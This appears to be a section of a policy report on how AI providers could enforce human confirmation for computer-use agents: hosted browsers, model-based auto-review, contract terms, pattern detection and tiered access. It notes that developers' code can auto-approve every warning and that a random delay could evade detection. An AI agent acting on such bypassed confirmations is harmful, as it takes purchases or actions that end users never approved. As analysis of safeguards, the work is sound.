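OpenAI lets developers attach a `safety_identifier` to their requests to tell end users apart, and since June 2026 a dashboard has shown blocked requests by identifier. This could help a developer find one abusive customer among thousands. The identifier doesn't prove that a customer approved anything, because the developer supplies it.

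To get better proof, the provider would have to ask the customer directly, perhaps through its own phone app with a fingerprint scan, as ChatGPT Wallet does. Every application's customers would then need an account or a registered device with the model provider. Many developers would object to sending their customers to another company in the middle of a purchase.

OpenAI doesn't always expect a person to approve an action. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes human review as a pause in which "a person or policy" can approve or reject a sensitive action. In its software library for building agents, the developer's code can approve certain tool calls immediately, so the run continues without waiting for anyone. This makes sense when the code applies a narrow rule, such as the 20-euro refund limit. But a provider that accepts approval from code can't easily exclude code that approves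 everything.

### Hosting the browser

A provider that runs the browser no longer has to trust the application's reports. OpenAI runs the hosted browser in the Agents API, although the developer's application still handles website approvals and sign-in.

OpenAI's announcement doesn't describe a takeover screen, so the developer presumably has to build the part the customer sees. The important difference from the computer tool is that OpenAI can keep the browser waiting until the application answers, although an application could still approve every site automatically.

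Hosting may also solve the problem of telling an agent's question from its final answer. According to OpenAI, an application using the Agents API can receive a notification when the agent finishes or needs input. A developer could use the notification to contact a customer who has left the screen.

On 30 October, OpenAI added automatic review to the Agents API for eligible projects. If the developer turns it on, a model approves or denies certain tool and permission requests based on the risk and what the conversation shows the user wanted. It is unclear whether these requests include website approvals in the hosted browser. The feature resembles Auto-review, which made GPT-5.6 Sol much safer in OpenAI's test. It also suits tasks where no person is available to approve requests.

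Developers who run the loop themselves have to arrange their own review. In its advice on security testing, OpenAI says that applications built on its Responses API, which includes the computer tool, don't automatically get Codex's Auto-review. It recommends a separate reviewer that sees the exact proposed action and only the context it needs. If the reviewer doesn't respond in time, the application should deny the action.

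#### What hosting costs

Hosting costs money and gives the provider more data. Developers pay OpenAI for the machines it hosts as well as for the model, and automatic review uses extra tokens. OpenAI offers data residency for the Agents API only in the United States and doesn't offer zero data retention, even if the developer supplies the machine. A European bank that must keep its data in Europe might therefore have to reject the hosted browser, however good its safeguards are.

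A hosted browser also can't normally reach a company's internal websites unless the company opens a connection to it, so it is a poor fit for much back-office work. If many applications' customers sign in through browsers run by one provider, that provider becomes an attractive target for anyone trying to steal logged-in sessions.

Not every provider offers this option. Anthropic's computer-use tool isn't currently available in Claude Managed Agents, its service for running developers' agents.

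Companies that rent out browsers could enforce some of the same limits. OpenAI lists four that work with its tools (Browserbase, Browser Use, Daytona and E2B) and tells developers to use the host's network rules to restrict which sites a session can reach. A host that applied a basic blocklist by default would protect its customers whichever model they used. It could also report the browser's address directly to the model provider, so the provider wouldn't have to rely on the application for it. Either change would mean more work for the host, which can now leave that work to the developer.

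Hosting can also let website owners control agents' access to their sites. Because OpenAI signs the cloud browser's requests, the security company HUMAN can verify them and let site owners set permissions for the agent. If OpenAI signed requests from developers' hosted browsers in the same way, a bank could block those agents itself. A site can't reliably block agents when each application runs an ordinary browser.

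### Duties in the contract

In May 2026, Google told developers that its terms of service did not allow them to bypass requests for human confirmation. A developer who used Google's current sample function unchanged with real customers would break such a rule.

A contractual duty gives the provider grounds to close an account, which a recommendation in a guide may not. It also requires very little work from the provider, since the developer has to build the approval screen. But the provider can't easily detect a breach.

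Providers could still detect some automatic acknowledgements by looking at patterns across many warnings. If an application acknowledges thousands of warnings, each within a second, and never declines one, a person is probably not reading them. A dishonest developer could add a random delay, but most developers who acknowledge warnings automatically have probably just left a setting on. A message from the provider might persuade them to turn it off.

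A strict ban is also awkward for applications that have no user. The shop with the nightly checkout test would have to either break the terms or employ someone to approve fake purchases. Google's `disabled_safety_policies` setting is a better solution because the shop can turn off the financial policy openly. Google can then see which applications run without it, which it couldn't do if they all sent false acknowledgements.

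Anthropic tells developers to explain the risks to end users and get their consent before enabling computer use in a product. This helps users who may not know what the product's agent can do. But a user who accepts the general risks hasn't approved a particular purchase later, and may have clicked through the notice without reading it. Anthropic separately tells developers not to use Claude for tasks that involve sensitive user information without human oversight. This is closer to requiring confirmation, but the developer decides what counts as oversight.

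OpenAI's guidance on which actions need confirmation is more specific. A provider could make a list like that a condition of use for consumer applications and exempt internal testing. It would then have to decide which applications serve consumers, and the same company may have both consumer applications and internal tests.

### Approval before access

A provider that requires registration, as Microsoft did for computer-use-preview, can turn away applicants with no plausible legitimate use, and it knows whom to contact when something goes wrong. It could also ask to see an app's confirmation screen before granting access.

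Registration is more useful against misuse than against mistakes. A fraudster may fail the eligibility check, but a respectable company can pass it and then copy sample code that acknowledges every warning, or change its software after approval. Registration also delays honest developers, and small ones may find it harder to qualify than large ones.

Restricting access has also become harder because general-purpose models can now use computers. When computer use required a special preview model, a provider could restrict that model without affecting anything else. Now a developer can have a general-purpose model operate a browser through ordinary functions, so a provider would have to restrict the whole model to be sure of controlling that use.

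OpenAI does restrict access to whole models when it considers the risk high enough. It offers GPT-6 Rosalind, a model for biological research, only to approved organisations. Its Daybreak programme for security work has two levels of access. Daybreak Blue provides general-purpose models for most defensive work, while Daybreak Red requires separate approval and provides models trained for tasks such as penetration testing.

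A provider could use similar levels for computer use. Any developer could use the tool with its safeguards on, but would need approval to turn off confirmations for payments or messages to strangers. Anthropic already has a similar requirement for customers who want to turn off its classifiers. The shop with the nightly test would have to apply once, and the provider would need staff to read its application.
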